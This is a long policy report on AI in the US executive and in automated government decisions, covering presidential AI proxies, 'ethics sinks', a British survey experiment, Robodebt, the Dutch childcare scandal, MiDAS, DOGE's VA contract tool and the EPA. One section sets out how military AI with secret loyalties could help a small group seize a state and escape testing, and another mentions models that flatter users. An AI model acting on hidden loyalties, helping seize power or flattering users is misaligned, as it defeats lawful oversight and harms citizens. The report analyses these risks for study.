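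In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) disagrees with Rozenshtein and expects presidents to gain more by drawing information up into a single model in the Oval Office than by pushing their preferences down. The president would consult a central hub connected to several specialised AI agents, perhaps one for each department or one each for briefings, legal analysis and criticism of plans. Each agent would have its own data, so facts that one invented might not reach the others.

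If Downs was right that reports grow rosier at every layer, a president who could search the original files would learn a great deal. But agencies would still write those files, and once they knew the president's model read them, they would have a reason to write them differently.

DiNapoli finds few legal restrictions on such a model. Most current limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which don't bind the president. Constitutional privacy rights and some record-keeping duties would still apply. He also worries about models that flatter their users and about presidents who stop using their own judgement. In that case the model would strengthen the presidency without necessarily carrying out the president's wishes.

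In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith pressed Rozenshtein on whether the proxy would work. In September 2025 an American commander ordered a second strike on a suspected drug boat from Venezuela, and President Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted it. Goldsmith asked whether a model trained on Trump's preferences would have done any better than the people in charge. Rozenshtein suspected that Trump would have approved the strike as long as it brought no bad publicity. He also conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable, and a model can't be trained to copy a preference that doesn't exist.

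Goldsmith also doubted that the government was competent enough to build such a system within three to five years. He thought a sensible president might want some models to follow a trusted defence secretary or a lower-ranking expert, which would keep many people involved.

Rozenshtein replied that the proxy would matter most in obscure decisions that no political appointee is watching, and that it only has to follow the president's wishes more closely than officials do now. That is the right comparison, but neither he nor Goldsmith cites anyone who has made it. Rozenshtein also claims, more modestly, that even a 10% gain in presidential power would matter, a gain that wouldn't require a perfect proxy.

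### Nobody's decision

Rozenshtein's lecture includes a scenario that fits awkwardly with his thesis. At 3:47 one morning, a foreign military's AI probes the American electricity grid. The AI at US Cyber Command detects the probe, chooses a counterattack under permissions officials granted in advance, and within three minutes has disabled some of the attacker's air defences. A human officer learns of it at 3:51 and the president at breakfast, so the presidency has used enormous power without the president deciding anything.

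Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for a gap in responsibility that people fail to notice because they treat the software as the responsible party. Suppose a benefits office wrongly rejects a claim. The caseworker blames the system, the manager blames the vendor, and the vendor replies that the office chose the settings. Each is partly right, but if they all agree that "the system" made the decision, nobody has to answer for it.

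Bureaucracies have always spread responsibility around. Schmitz and Bryson cite Christopher Hood and Martin Lodge's theory of a bargain in which officials give up much of their freedom to decide and, in return, carry little personal blame as long as they follow the rules. This is tolerable because somebody above them, and eventually an elected politician, answers for the result. An ethics sink breaks that chain of accountability. The researcher Madeleine Elish describes the opposite injustice, a "moral crumple zone", in which a human supervisor takes the blame for a system they couldn't steer.

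Schmitz and Bryson blame such gaps on choices about the design of the software and the institution, while many critics consider them an unavoidable result of putting AI into government. Schmitz and Bryson argue that officials can answer for a program's output without understanding its inner workings. If the program marks the points on which two documents disagree, for example, an official can read the documents and check its work. The agency has to assign someone to do this and give that person the power to act on the result.

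Schmitz and Bryson go too far when they say that this kind of checking is always feasible in a bureaucracy. It works well for a pair of documents, but less well for a bias spread across 50,000 benefit decisions that each look reasonable on their own. They themselves warn that many people trust AI outputs indiscriminately, so a reviewer may approve even obvious errors.

An ethics sink can be deliberate, since a decision that reflects nobody's intention may suit managers who want to avoid blame.

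### Presidential control as a cure

Voters choose the president but can't choose or remove agency officials. The Washington Examiner endorses Trump's complaint that the bureaucracy is slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to fire. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, Smith (2026) welcomed the Supreme Court's ruling and stressed that it lets any president remove people who exercise executive authority. On this view, an agency that protects its jurisdiction or reinterprets its orders is obstructing the president whom voters elected.

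When Rozenshtein compared an AI-run executive to dictatorship, Goldsmith asked where the dictatorship is if the president is elected and the AI obeys the law. Schneier and Sanders (2025), who criticize the idea, accept in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* that AI could in theory let new leaders carry out their voters' wishes quickly. An AI system also has no career to advance, so replacing Downs's climbers and zealots with software could remove a source of agency drift.

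But the president is only one of an agency's principals. Congress, which writes the laws, is another. In the pollution rule example, Congress couldn't overrule any level from 40 to 60, and the agency's staff chose 58. A president who instructs the software that enforces the rule can choose any level in that range instead. One president might pick 40 and the next 60, and each change could take effect the day after the inauguration. The staff's 58 was agency drift, but businesses could plan around it. Schneier and Sanders call this steadying effect of a large permanent staff "ballast".

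Even enforcing a law to the letter can depart from what Congress intended. Rozenshtein argues that legislators set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would pursue serious cases and ignore trivial ones. A president who ordered software to find and punish every violation, such as every visa overstay, would enforce the statute far more severely than Congress expected. Any legal requirement to use discretion rested partly on a shortage of staff, which automation removes.

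Goldsmith's argument also depends heavily on his condition that the AI obeys the law. Rozenshtein points out that researchers don't yet know how to guarantee this, and that a president could veto a bill requiring it. Until somebody solves both problems, presidential control removes human resistance to unlawful orders as well as lawful ones.

Presidents also have their own interests, including winning elections, protecting allies and escaping blame. Self-interested agencies at least have different interests from one another, and rivals sometimes expose each other. Handing their work to software that obeys one person replaces those varied interests with that person's.

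Commentators disagree about how easily a later government could undo any of this. Schneier and Sanders think changing an AI system's instructions would be far simpler than replacing tens of thousands of officials, and that one altered prompt could turn a welfare programme against a particular group. The Washington Examiner, however, warns in an article's title that AI is making the bureaucracy "unfireable", and Wuttke and colleagues fear that governments will be unable to do without it. Both views could be right. A new president could quickly redirect the software and still be unable to run the agency without it, because the people who knew how would have left.

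### Do citizens feel more in control?

If AI makes government more responsive, voters ought to feel that they have more say. Wuttke and colleagues ran a survey experiment on how people in Britain react to AI in government, and registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They recruited 1,201 adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and analysed 1,198 responses.

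Each participant read three short descriptions of public services, one each on tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. In each, either people did the work or AI did it faster and more consistently. Some of the AI versions added a problem: the government had become dependent on the AI, the AI's decisions were hard to challenge, or nobody could see how it reached them. After each description, participants rated from 1 to 7 their trust in government and their sense that people like them were losing control.

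| Description | Trust in government | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependence | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and decisions hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and opaque decisions | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The share of participants who felt a loss of control (those above the midpoint of the control scale) rose from 45.4% with human officials to 81.6% when the description mentioned dependence. Depending on which of the three problems they read about, between 65.6% and 70.5% of participants wanted the government to use less AI.

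These larger effects are less informative than the smaller ones because the descriptions were heavily loaded. The tax version about challenging decisions, for instance, ends with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", which was unlikely to reassure readers. Participants also never read about human officials whose decisions were equally opaque or hard to challenge, so the experiment can't separate dislike of AI from dislike of unaccountable government.

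The second row of the table shows that participants who read only good things about AI trusted the government more but still felt less in control. The effect on control was small, at 0.36 points. Wuttke and colleagues call it robust across all three services, but for welfare alone it was 0.23 points and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and the participants, though balanced by age, sex and politics, were not a random sample of the public.

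The study measured feelings, and people can feel powerless even when their government is doing exactly what they voted for. But its findings undermine the assumption that faster and more consistent service will make citizens feel in charge. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early gains encourage governments to automate more and the public notices the drawbacks only later.

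### Seizing power with obedient machines

In the extreme case, a few people use military or police AI to take over a state. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this possibility in 2025, and Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, outlines how it could happen. The argument needs four premises:

1. Seizing a state normally takes the cooperation of many people, and their refusal is an important obstacle.
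2. AI will be able to replace enough of those people.
3. The AI will obey a person or small group even against the law.
4. Nobody will discover the plan and stop it in time.

The first premise has some support. Hadshar notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, although wealth and respect for elections could explain that as well as soldiers' readiness to refuse. She also points to coups that a few battalions won by persuading other forces to stay out of the way, so plotters may need far fewer willing soldiers than the size of an army suggests, and correspondingly less AI.

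The second premise can hold even if machines can't do everything. Rozenshtein reports that 20 people using the Pentagon's Maven software can match the work of 2,000, and that an F-16 flown by AI has fought human pilots in mock dogfights. Each reduces the number of people whose consent a commander needs, though neither shows that AI could hold a capital city.

Hadshar describes three ways in which the third premise could come true. A government might openly build military AI to obey its leader. A developer, a foreign power or a faction might secretly train it to be loyal to them. Or someone with a large lead in hacking might take control of it. Even careful testing could miss secret loyalties, which would also help to satisfy the fourth premise. A military that feared losing a war might rush the tests.

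There are good reasons to doubt that all four premises will hold. Hadshar accepts that AI may be less powerful than she fears, that existing institutions may adapt, and that people who hold power now will fight hard to keep it. Plotters might also be afraid to rely on AI that could turn on them. She considers the danger serious but far from certain, and does not estimate its probability.

Governments have the most influence over the third premise, because they decide what their own military systems must obey before deploying them. Outside supervision of those systems could help, but it matters who supervises. Hadshar warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials.

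## What happened when agencies automated decisions about people?

Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Michigan's MiDAS are among the best documented cases of agencies automating decisions about people. In each, an agency demanded money from thousands of people who didn't owe it. In the Netherlands and Michigan, the agency also labeled many of them fraudsters.

These systems were much simpler than modern AI agents. Robodebt and MiDAS applied rules that people had written in advance. Australia's Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, called Robodebt "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The Dutch tax office used a model that learned from examples, but only to pick applications for officials to check. Like AI agents, however, Robodebt and MiDAS acted on thousands of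 people without an official approving each step.

### A year's income in 26 slices

Australians on benefits report their earnings each fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight depends on what they report. In July 2015 the Department of Human Services began comparing those reports with tax office records, which showed income for the whole year. The software divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight. If that came to more than the person had reported, the department asked for evidence and billed anyone who couldn't supply it.

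In an invented example with simplified benefit rules, Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in all. Then her contract ends and she lawfully claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She truthfully reports earning nothing.

| Each fortnight | Real income | Assumed income | Benefit paid | Benefit due, by the software's sums |
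|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 13 (working) | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None claimed | – |
| Last 13 (on benefits) | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$600 | A$150 |

Mia seems to owe A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, when she owes nothing. The error doesn't cancel out over the year, because the software underestimates her pay only in the months when she claimed no benefit.

Averaging does no harm to someone on steady pay, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work. The department also went back as far as 2010–11 and put the burden of proof on Mia, so she might have needed payslips from a job she had left five years earlier.

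According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people before the scheme ended in November 2019, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government admitted that none of the debts based on averaging had a proper legal basis. About 13,000 of the people due compensation did have real debts, but they had paid more than they owed.

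### All or nothing in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax office paid parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. After a Bulgarian gang made headlines in 2013 for stealing other benefits, the office stepped up its checks. Its risk model used several dozen indicators to pick out suspicious applications, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The country's data protection authority later found this discriminatory.

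Officials then checked the selected applications by hand, and much of the harm came from the rule they applied. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a family could lose its allowance for the whole year over any error, even a missing signature. Suppose a parent received €10,000 and had to add €1,000 of her own, but paid only €900. The office could demand the full €10,000 back, although the childcare centre already had the money. Poorer parents got larger allowances, so they could have to repay more.

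When the office suspected a childcare organisation, it also stopped payments to every parent who used it, before investigating them individually. Managers talked of an "80/20" split between guilty and innocent parents, but nobody had figures to support it. When parents asked to repay at a pace they could afford, the office refused around two thirds of them, citing malice or gross negligence.

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2004 and 2019, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). It is unclear how much the risk model contributed, because parliament left the use of risk profiles out of the 2020 inquiry. But even a perfectly fair model would have sent families into a process that reclaimed their entire benefit over a missing signature.

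### Michigan's fraud machine

MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, went live at the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency in October 2013. It compared what unemployed people had reported with their employers' records and sent the unemployed person a questionnaire if the two didn't match. People who didn't reply in time could be found guilty of fraud by default, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed money. In many cases no official had looked at the file.

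The agency stopped making these fully automated findings in August 2015 and later reviewed more than 20,000 of them. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency had been wrong in 93% of the cases the computer decided, which implies more than 18,000 false findings of fraud.

Staff had played some part in roughly 28,000 other cases. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). That is much better than 93%, although the cases may have differed in other ways, and the agency was still wrong in almost half of the cases it reviewed. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged people's quarterly wages, the same mistake that Robodebt later made.

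### What the agencies stood to gain

Human Services devised Robodebt itself and offered it to ministers as a way to save money. It promised 866,857 checks and savings of about A$1 billion. Most of that money would have gone to the national budget and none to the officials, but the department could expect to gain favour with its minister. Most of the savings never materialised. Government agencies spent A$971 million on the scheme, excluding refunds and compensation, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

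The Dutch tax office had a more direct incentive to be strict. In 2013 its benefits department received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recouped the money every year by awarding fewer incorrect benefits. Its directors ran the department on this basis until 2019. If they had become more lenient, they would have had trouble meeting that target.

Michigan's agency appears to have had the worst incentive of all, because penalties and interest from fraud cases went into its own contingent fund. The fund grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Michigan Public (2016) reported that Congressman Sander Levin demanded a full audit of it. The fund's growth shows that the agency profited from false findings, but not that anyone designed MiDAS for that purpose.

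### What became of the warnings

In 2014, before Robodebt began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was in charge of benefits policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The department repeated the concern throughout January and February 2015, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ. The minister, Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, signed a document that mentioned that new legislation might be needed.

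Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, dealt with the objection by telling Social Services that the scheme wouldn't use averaging, though he knew it would. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Withnell's deception of his colleagues was serious corrupt conduct. The commission wasn't satisfied that he had meant to mislead ministers, because by then he may have believed the scheme needed no new law.

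In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, asked Social Services for its legal advice on Robodebt. The department had earlier raised concerns about the scheme, but Serena Wilson, one of its senior officials, left the 2014 advice out of the first reply. When the Ombudsman did receive it, she misleadingly claimed that the scheme had changed since the lawyers wrote it. The Ombudsman concluded that Robodebt complied with the law, and the scheme ran for more than two more years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found Wilson's conduct seriously corrupt too.

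Dutch officials repeatedly warned of trouble, and their warnings went unheeded without anyone having to hide a document. In 2009 the government's own lawyer advised the tax office that it could cut an allowance in proportion to the error, and called the all-or-nothing approach merely "arguable", but the tax office chose all or nothing. In 2013 officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs told their minister that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents who hadn't known the rules. A year later tax officials suggested reclaiming only what a parent had failed to pay, but this time officials at Social Affairs opposed a change and the idea was dropped.

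In March 2017 a specialist in the benefits department sent its managers a memo describing the department's mistakes in one group of cases and arguing for compensation. The memo never reached the minister responsible, Eric Wiebes. That September he told parliament in writing that there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic. Renske Leijten, an MP who campaigned for the families, told DutchNews (*Renske Leijten*, 2020) that ordinary officials had seen the damage and that nobody had listened.

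Michigan never held a public inquiry like these, so outsiders know much less about what staff said while MiDAS was running.

### Who stopped them, and who paid

*Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* (Schneider, 2023) recounts that an Australian tribunal rejected debts calculated by averaging income in individual cases for years. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so the department could lose each case and keep sending out bills. A test case in the Federal Court and advice from the government's own Solicitor-General in September 2019 finally ended the practice.

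The Dutch courts were part of the problem, because the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld all-or-nothing repayment until October 2019. The National Ombudsman had exposed one group of cases in 2017, but ministers treated it as an isolated incident. Parliament forced the tax office to suspend debt collection in November 2019, and proportionate repayment began that Christmas.

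In Michigan, unemployed workers and a trade union sued in April 2015, four months before the agency turned off the automatic findings.

Taxpayers paid most of the bill. Australia cancelled the debts, refunded the money and paid another A$112 million, including legal costs. More than half of the recipients got less than A$300 each, according to Money magazine. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022, and *UIA Director Dale's letter to the OAG* (Dale, 2023) put the cost of replacing MiDAS at $78 million. The Dutch government promised each family at least €30,000.

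Individuals faced few consequences. The Australian commission cleared Morrison and three officials of corruption. It didn't refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because a criminal court can't use their most damaging admissions, which they made at the commission's hearings. The entire Dutch government resigned in January 2021 (DutchNews, 2021), but Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker prime minister and then led the next government.

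### Cutting contracts with a language model

A more recent case involved newer technology and took much less time. In February 2025 President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer from the cost-cutting team DOGE with no experience in government or health care, had the job of finding contracts to cut. ProPublica (2025) obtained his code and reported that he finished the first version on his second day.

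The tool gave older OpenAI models roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract, which usually contain little more than a summary. It prompted them to judge whether the work directly supported patient care and labelled contracts that didn't as "munchable", flagging more than 2,000. The models produced a value of $34 million for each of more than a thousand contracts, although some were worth only $35,000. The flagged contracts covered a core part of the VA's own purchasing system and, as ProPublica found, internet service.

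ProPublica showed the code to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, who all thought it was flawed. Lavingia admitted mistakes and said he "would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". He passed his list to VA employees, and both he and the VA said people reviewed contracts before cancelling them. ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine for cancer research. The VA might have cancelled some of them anyway.

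It is hard to tell how thorough the human review was. VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited them to one sentence of at most 255 characters.

Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee counted 655 cancellations, dozens more than the VA had disclosed, according to ProPublica. Two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate. DOGE fired Lavingia after he gave a magazine interview about his work.

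DOGE's savings claims also deserve suspicion, whether or not AI was involved. Defense News (2026) reported that the GAO found DOGE had claimed $1.76 billion for ending a military health contract that had not been ended. DOGE never corrected the claim.

### Self-interest, pressure or incompetence?

Pressure to save money explains the start of Robodebt better than a department's greed does. In a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes described the lengths to which officials went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". The idea came from the department, though, so ministers didn't simply impose it. Self-interest better explains why the scheme lasted. Misleading an ombudsman about old legal advice looks very much like an attempt to avoid blame.

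The judge who approved the first settlement disagreed in 2021. He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful, and he preferred "stuff up" to conspiracy as an explanation. The later inquiries, which had far more documents and witnesses, found deliberate deception, which incompetence alone can't explain.

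In the Dutch case, it is hard to separate self-interest from political pressure, because the €25 million deal gave the tax office a financial reason to do what politicians wanted. Politicians demanded toughness on fraud and cut the office's budget, and the office then had to fund its checks with the benefits it took away. The parliamentary committee also blamed the legislators who had rejected a hardship clause and the judges who upheld the harshest reading of the law. Four ministers said under oath that they hadn't known important facts. They had an interest in saying so, but their testimony is consistent with the committee's finding that information was shared poorly within and between ministries.

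In Michigan, the record points most strongly to incompetence, despite the contingent fund. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that a later state audit found the agency still hadn't programmed its fraud software correctly. It had set penalties too low about half the time and may have missed $840 million. An agency bent on collecting penalties would presumably have fixed that first. But the audit covers a later period, and an agency can be both greedy and bad at programming.

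The 30-day deadline and a hastily written tool explain most of what went wrong at the VA. Niskanen's theory that agencies seek larger budgets predicts the opposite of what happened, since the tool was meant to cut the department's spending. The tool served the aims of the White House, which had sent its own people into the department.

### Systems that never made the news

All of these cases became known because they went wrong. Systems that work rarely prompt public inquiries, and some failures go unnoticed, so we can't tell from scandals how often automation fails. Robodebt's victims could at least see a bill and dispute it, but a person whom software ranks last may never find out.

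The EPA's waste inspection model went much better, partly because managers waited for a field test before adopting it. Its false alarms also do little harm, since an inspector makes a wasted trip and records that nothing was wrong. In Robodebt, the department treated a failure to answer its letter as confirmation of an overpayment, so it could not distinguish people who were too ill or confused to reply from people who had been overpaid.

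The EPA model ranks businesses, but the US Social Security Administration has used prediction on individuals since the late 2000s. Its software picks out new disability claims that are very likely to succeed, so that staff can decide them sooner. The software can't refuse a claim. If it misses one, the claimant waits in the ordinary queue and an examiner still considers the case. Nobody receives a false accusation or a bill, though the system could be unfair if it kept missing the same kinds of people.

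## Should technical experts in agencies such as the EPA shape how AI is deployed?

EPA staff who knew the waste sites were sceptical when researchers offered them a model for choosing which sites to inspect. The field test that followed is the main reason to trust the model now. Career experts can shape their own agency's use of AI in this way, and they can also write the rules for software that other people use in their field.

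The EPA has written some rules of this kind. Some power stations and factories use software to estimate their emissions from readings such as temperature and fuel flow, instead of measuring the gas in the chimney. Some versions of the software are neural networks, the type of program behind most modern AI. Since 2009 an EPA specification has required operators to compare the predictions with real measurements before relying on them, and to keep checking afterwards.

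Experts who choose tools for their own agency answer to managers who may want a particular result, and those who write rules for companies also face pressure from the companies.

### What experts know

Environmental data are easy for outsiders to misread. When a laboratory finds too little of a chemical to measure, analysts often enter half the smallest amount the instrument can detect, so a column of identical figures may contain no measurements. A site with no recorded violations may be clean, or inspectors may never have visited it. A programmer who doesn't know this can train a model that predicts the habits of laboratories and inspectors instead of pollution.

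Experts are also better at predicting where a model will fail. The EPA's research and chemicals offices use machine-learning tools such as OPERA, which estimates a chemical's properties from its structure, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. Such models work well on chemicals similar to those they were trained on, but they can produce an equally precise figure for a chemical unlike any of them. A chemist can often recognize such a chemical from its structure.

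Then there is the cost of a mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives each new chemical a probability p of being dangerous. A laboratory test costs $200,000 and always finds the danger. If the EPA skips the test and the chemical is dangerous, the harm comes to $10 million. Testing is worthwhile when

p × $10,000,000 > $200,000

which means whenever p is above 2%. Many programs use a cutoff of 50% unless somebody changes it. A contractor who left it there would wave through a chemical with a 40% chance of being dangerous.

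### What expertise doesn't settle

The $10 million in that example depends partly on a value judgment. Toxicologists can estimate how many people would fall ill, but they can't determine from toxicology how much the country should spend to spare one person the illness. If officials value the harm at $40 million, the cutoff drops to 0.5% and the EPA has to test many more chemicals, even though the chemistry hasn't changed. Wagner (2025), in *How Not to Design Expert Bureaucracy*, a study of the law that governs American government scientists, points out that technical work is full of such choices and that scientists often don't acknowledge them.

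Wagner recounts that technical agencies in the United States worked with few legal checks until the 1940s, by which time even many of their supporters had lost faith in them. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 let the public comment on proposed rules and challenge them in court. A few years later Justice William Douglas warned that unchecked expertise could become "a monster which rules with no practical limits on its discretion".

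Experts also favour their own field, as Downs's zealots and advocates do. A specialist in air pollution will tend to think that air pollution deserves the money, and a specialist in AI will tend to see tasks that AI could do. Wagner cites circumstantial evidence that career staff recommend outside reviewers who are likely to agree with them. In 2003 the GAO found that reviewers had "overwhelmingly supported" the Fish and Wildlife Service's proposals on endangered species, although the proposals may simply have been good.

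The most familiar objection is capture, in which an agency serves the industry it should be regulating, even without bribery. Suppose a rule would cost one company $50 million and save 50 million people $2 each. The rule is worth having because the total savings are $100 million. But the company will readily spend $1 million on lawyers and scientists to fight it, and nobody will take a day off work to defend $2. The regulators hear from the company constantly, need its data and may hope to work for it one day.

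Agencies that use AI also depend on the companies that sell it. In *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), Maslin, the EPA's chief AI officer, lists work with Microsoft and Amazon as consulting outside experts. Both companies supply the EPA's cloud computing and build data centres that need air pollution permits. They have much to gain or lose from what the EPA's staff think of them, though that isn't evidence of capture.

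### Who commands the scientists?

Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, thinks these objections miss a larger problem. She reviewed the laws and court decisions that apply to scientists at health and environmental agencies, and concluded that many conscientious scientists could produce trustworthy work under them but hardly any could prove that their work was trustworthy.

Political appointees can intervene in scientific work at every stage, and they can usually keep it secret. Spoken instructions leave no record, and US freedom of information law exempts documents that are part of an agency's deliberations. Courts once applied this exemption to discussions of policy but not to facts, but by the late 1980s they had extended it to scientific analyses. Marking a document "draft" also helps to keep it from the public. In 2009 a court let the EPA withhold a computer model of groundwater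 flow because the model was a draft, and because choosing and calibrating its data counted as deliberation. The same reasoning could apply to many AI systems.

Wagner describes an EPA case in which opponents of an air quality standard produced evidence that the White House had chosen its level and that the agency's experts then had to justify it. An appeals court rejected the standard in 2013 because the scientific reasons were too thin, and didn't mention the interference.

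Wagner also cites two tallies. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, collected 60 examples of political interference in science, 93% of which favoured industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted 206 "attacks on science" in Trump's first term, compared with 98 under George W. Bush and 19 under Barack Obama. These figures show that interference happens, but they are a poor guide to how often, because both organisations campaign on the subject and most of the Brennan Center's examples came from whistleblowers.

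Public comment is supposed to expose bad science, but the public mostly doesn't take part. According to the studies Wagner cites, industry is the only participant in about half of the rules examined, and in the other half it often outnumbers public interest groups by more than ten to one. Wagner and two colleagues studied 90 EPA standards for toxic air pollutants and found that about half of industry's comments led to a change that weakened the rule. No change made a rule stricter. Some of industry's criticisms were presumably correct, but it is hard to believe that all the errors in the EPA's drafts made the rules too strict.

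Judges make the imbalance worse by generally refusing to hear objections that nobody raised during the comment period, so an agency's safest course is to satisfy whoever is likely to sue. If the agency changes a proposed rule too much after receiving comments, it may have to take comments again. The EPA has therefore learned to settle technical disputes with industry before it publishes a proposal, when it has no legal duty to record the conversations.

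Outside reviewers could catch some of this if political officials didn't choose them. The legal scholars Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel used campaign donations to estimate the politics of government advisers, including those on the EPA's Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. The committee's typical new member was liberal under Clinton, conservative under Bush and liberal again under Obama. In 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, barred scientists who held EPA grants from its advisory committees and loosened the conflict-of-interest policy for experts from industry.

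Some of Wagner's evidence concerns career staff rather than appointees. Whistleblowers in the EPA's chemicals programme reported that career managers had altered risk assessments without telling the scientists who wrote them. Wagner suspects that years of working closely with industry had made some staff more lenient towards it.

Her study has limits. She deliberately leaves out the many scientists who resist pressure, so it describes what the law permits, which is worse than what usually happens. It also covers a field in which companies have far more at stake than other participants. She mentions AI only in a footnote, where she warns that its use by political officials may make honest scientific work even harder.

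### The EPA in 2025 and 2026

The EPA's arrangements for AI are a test case for Wagner's concern. Under the compliance plan the agency wrote to satisfy OMB's rules, a "political level" board chaired by the deputy administrator sets priorities and approves policy. A subcommittee of staff with expertise in AI, law and the agency's programmes lists the agency's uses of AI, helps decide which are high-impact and advises Maslin on waivers. Maslin can also shut down a system that breaks the rules.

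There is a case for having politicians choose the goals and experts check the methods, as the plan does. But the plan lets the experts only make recommendations, not block a system or publish a disagreement. It reserves one board seat for scientific integrity, which goes to a representative of the committee that deals with it.

The plan's companion document raises doubts about how well the board knows its subject. In *EPA AI Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), Maslin reports 18 uses of AI, a count from August 2024 that was already 14 months old. Four months after the document appeared, the EPA's inventory listed 82. The EPA's website calls the two documents its "SI" plan and strategy, for super intelligence, which overstates the abilities of a set of tools that includes one for filing records.

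An AI prompt that EPA staff received in August 2025 shows how little technical skill can matter. The prompt was for checking water projects that Congress had already approved. Willson (2025) reports in *EPA taps AI to assess whether earmarked projects meet Trump priorities* that it flags phrases that don't fit the president's executive orders, such as "climate crisis" and "clean energy industries". A town's request for bigger storm drains would be flagged if it mentioned the climate crisis, even if the engineering was sound. A flag isn't a refusal, and the EPA said it was still committed to awarding the money as Congress had directed. But improving the model wouldn't address the obvious complaint, which is about what it was told to look for.

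Other tools affect what the experts read. The National Law Review notes that the EPA already uses a model to rank scientific papers for review when it revises its main air quality standards. The EPA doesn't class the model as high-impact. If the model systematically ranked one kind of study near the bottom, the scientists might miss those studies without ever knowing it.

The EPA has also said it might use AI to help read and answer public comments on "certain rulemakings", according to *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2025). In October 2025 the agency was rushing to repeal the endangerment finding, its 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health, which supports its climate rules. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Chemnick that AI calls for more transparency and public input the closer it comes to deciding,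 or even informing, major policy.

Outsiders have struggled to find out how well the EPA tests its riskier AI tools. The agency refused to release its impact assessments for high-impact AI, and two groups appealed in September 2026, according to *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026) by PEER, one of the two groups, which supports public employees who work on the environment. The assessments are the main evidence that the EPA has followed OMB's rules, so while they stay secret, the public has to rely on the agency's own assurances.

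Meanwhile the EPA has lost many of the people who could judge such tools. In July 2025 it announced that it would eliminate its Office of Research and Development, which had long supplied the science behind its work (PBS News, *EPA eliminates research and development office as it begins thousands of layoffs*, 2025). The office lost 456 employees to the government's resignation offer, more than any other part of the agency (Bogardus, *Where the ‘Fork’ took a bite out of EPA*, 2026). The whole agency was to shrink from more than 16,000 staff to 12,448 (Truthout, *Public Health Experts Sound the Alarm as Trump EPA Eliminates Research Arm*).

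Some of those losses probably bear directly on AI. When the EPA assessed its own use of AI in 2022, it gave itself two out of five. The main exception was "pockets of EPA researchers routinely using AI at expert levels", many of whom likely worked in the research office. The EPA also named a shortage of skilled staff as one of the biggest obstacles to using AI.

The EPA disputes that it is abandoning science and said a new science office would let it "prioritize research and science more than ever before" (NHPR, 2025). E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* reports that the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, expected the wider restructuring to save almost $750 million, and that members of the Senate's spending committee were "appalled" and demanded a halt. The agency went ahead with closing its research branch, and in February 2026 it told the remaining researchers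 that they would move to other offices in March, where their expertise would "directly support statutory and mission-essential functions" (Borst, 2026, *EPA to formally shutter research branch*).

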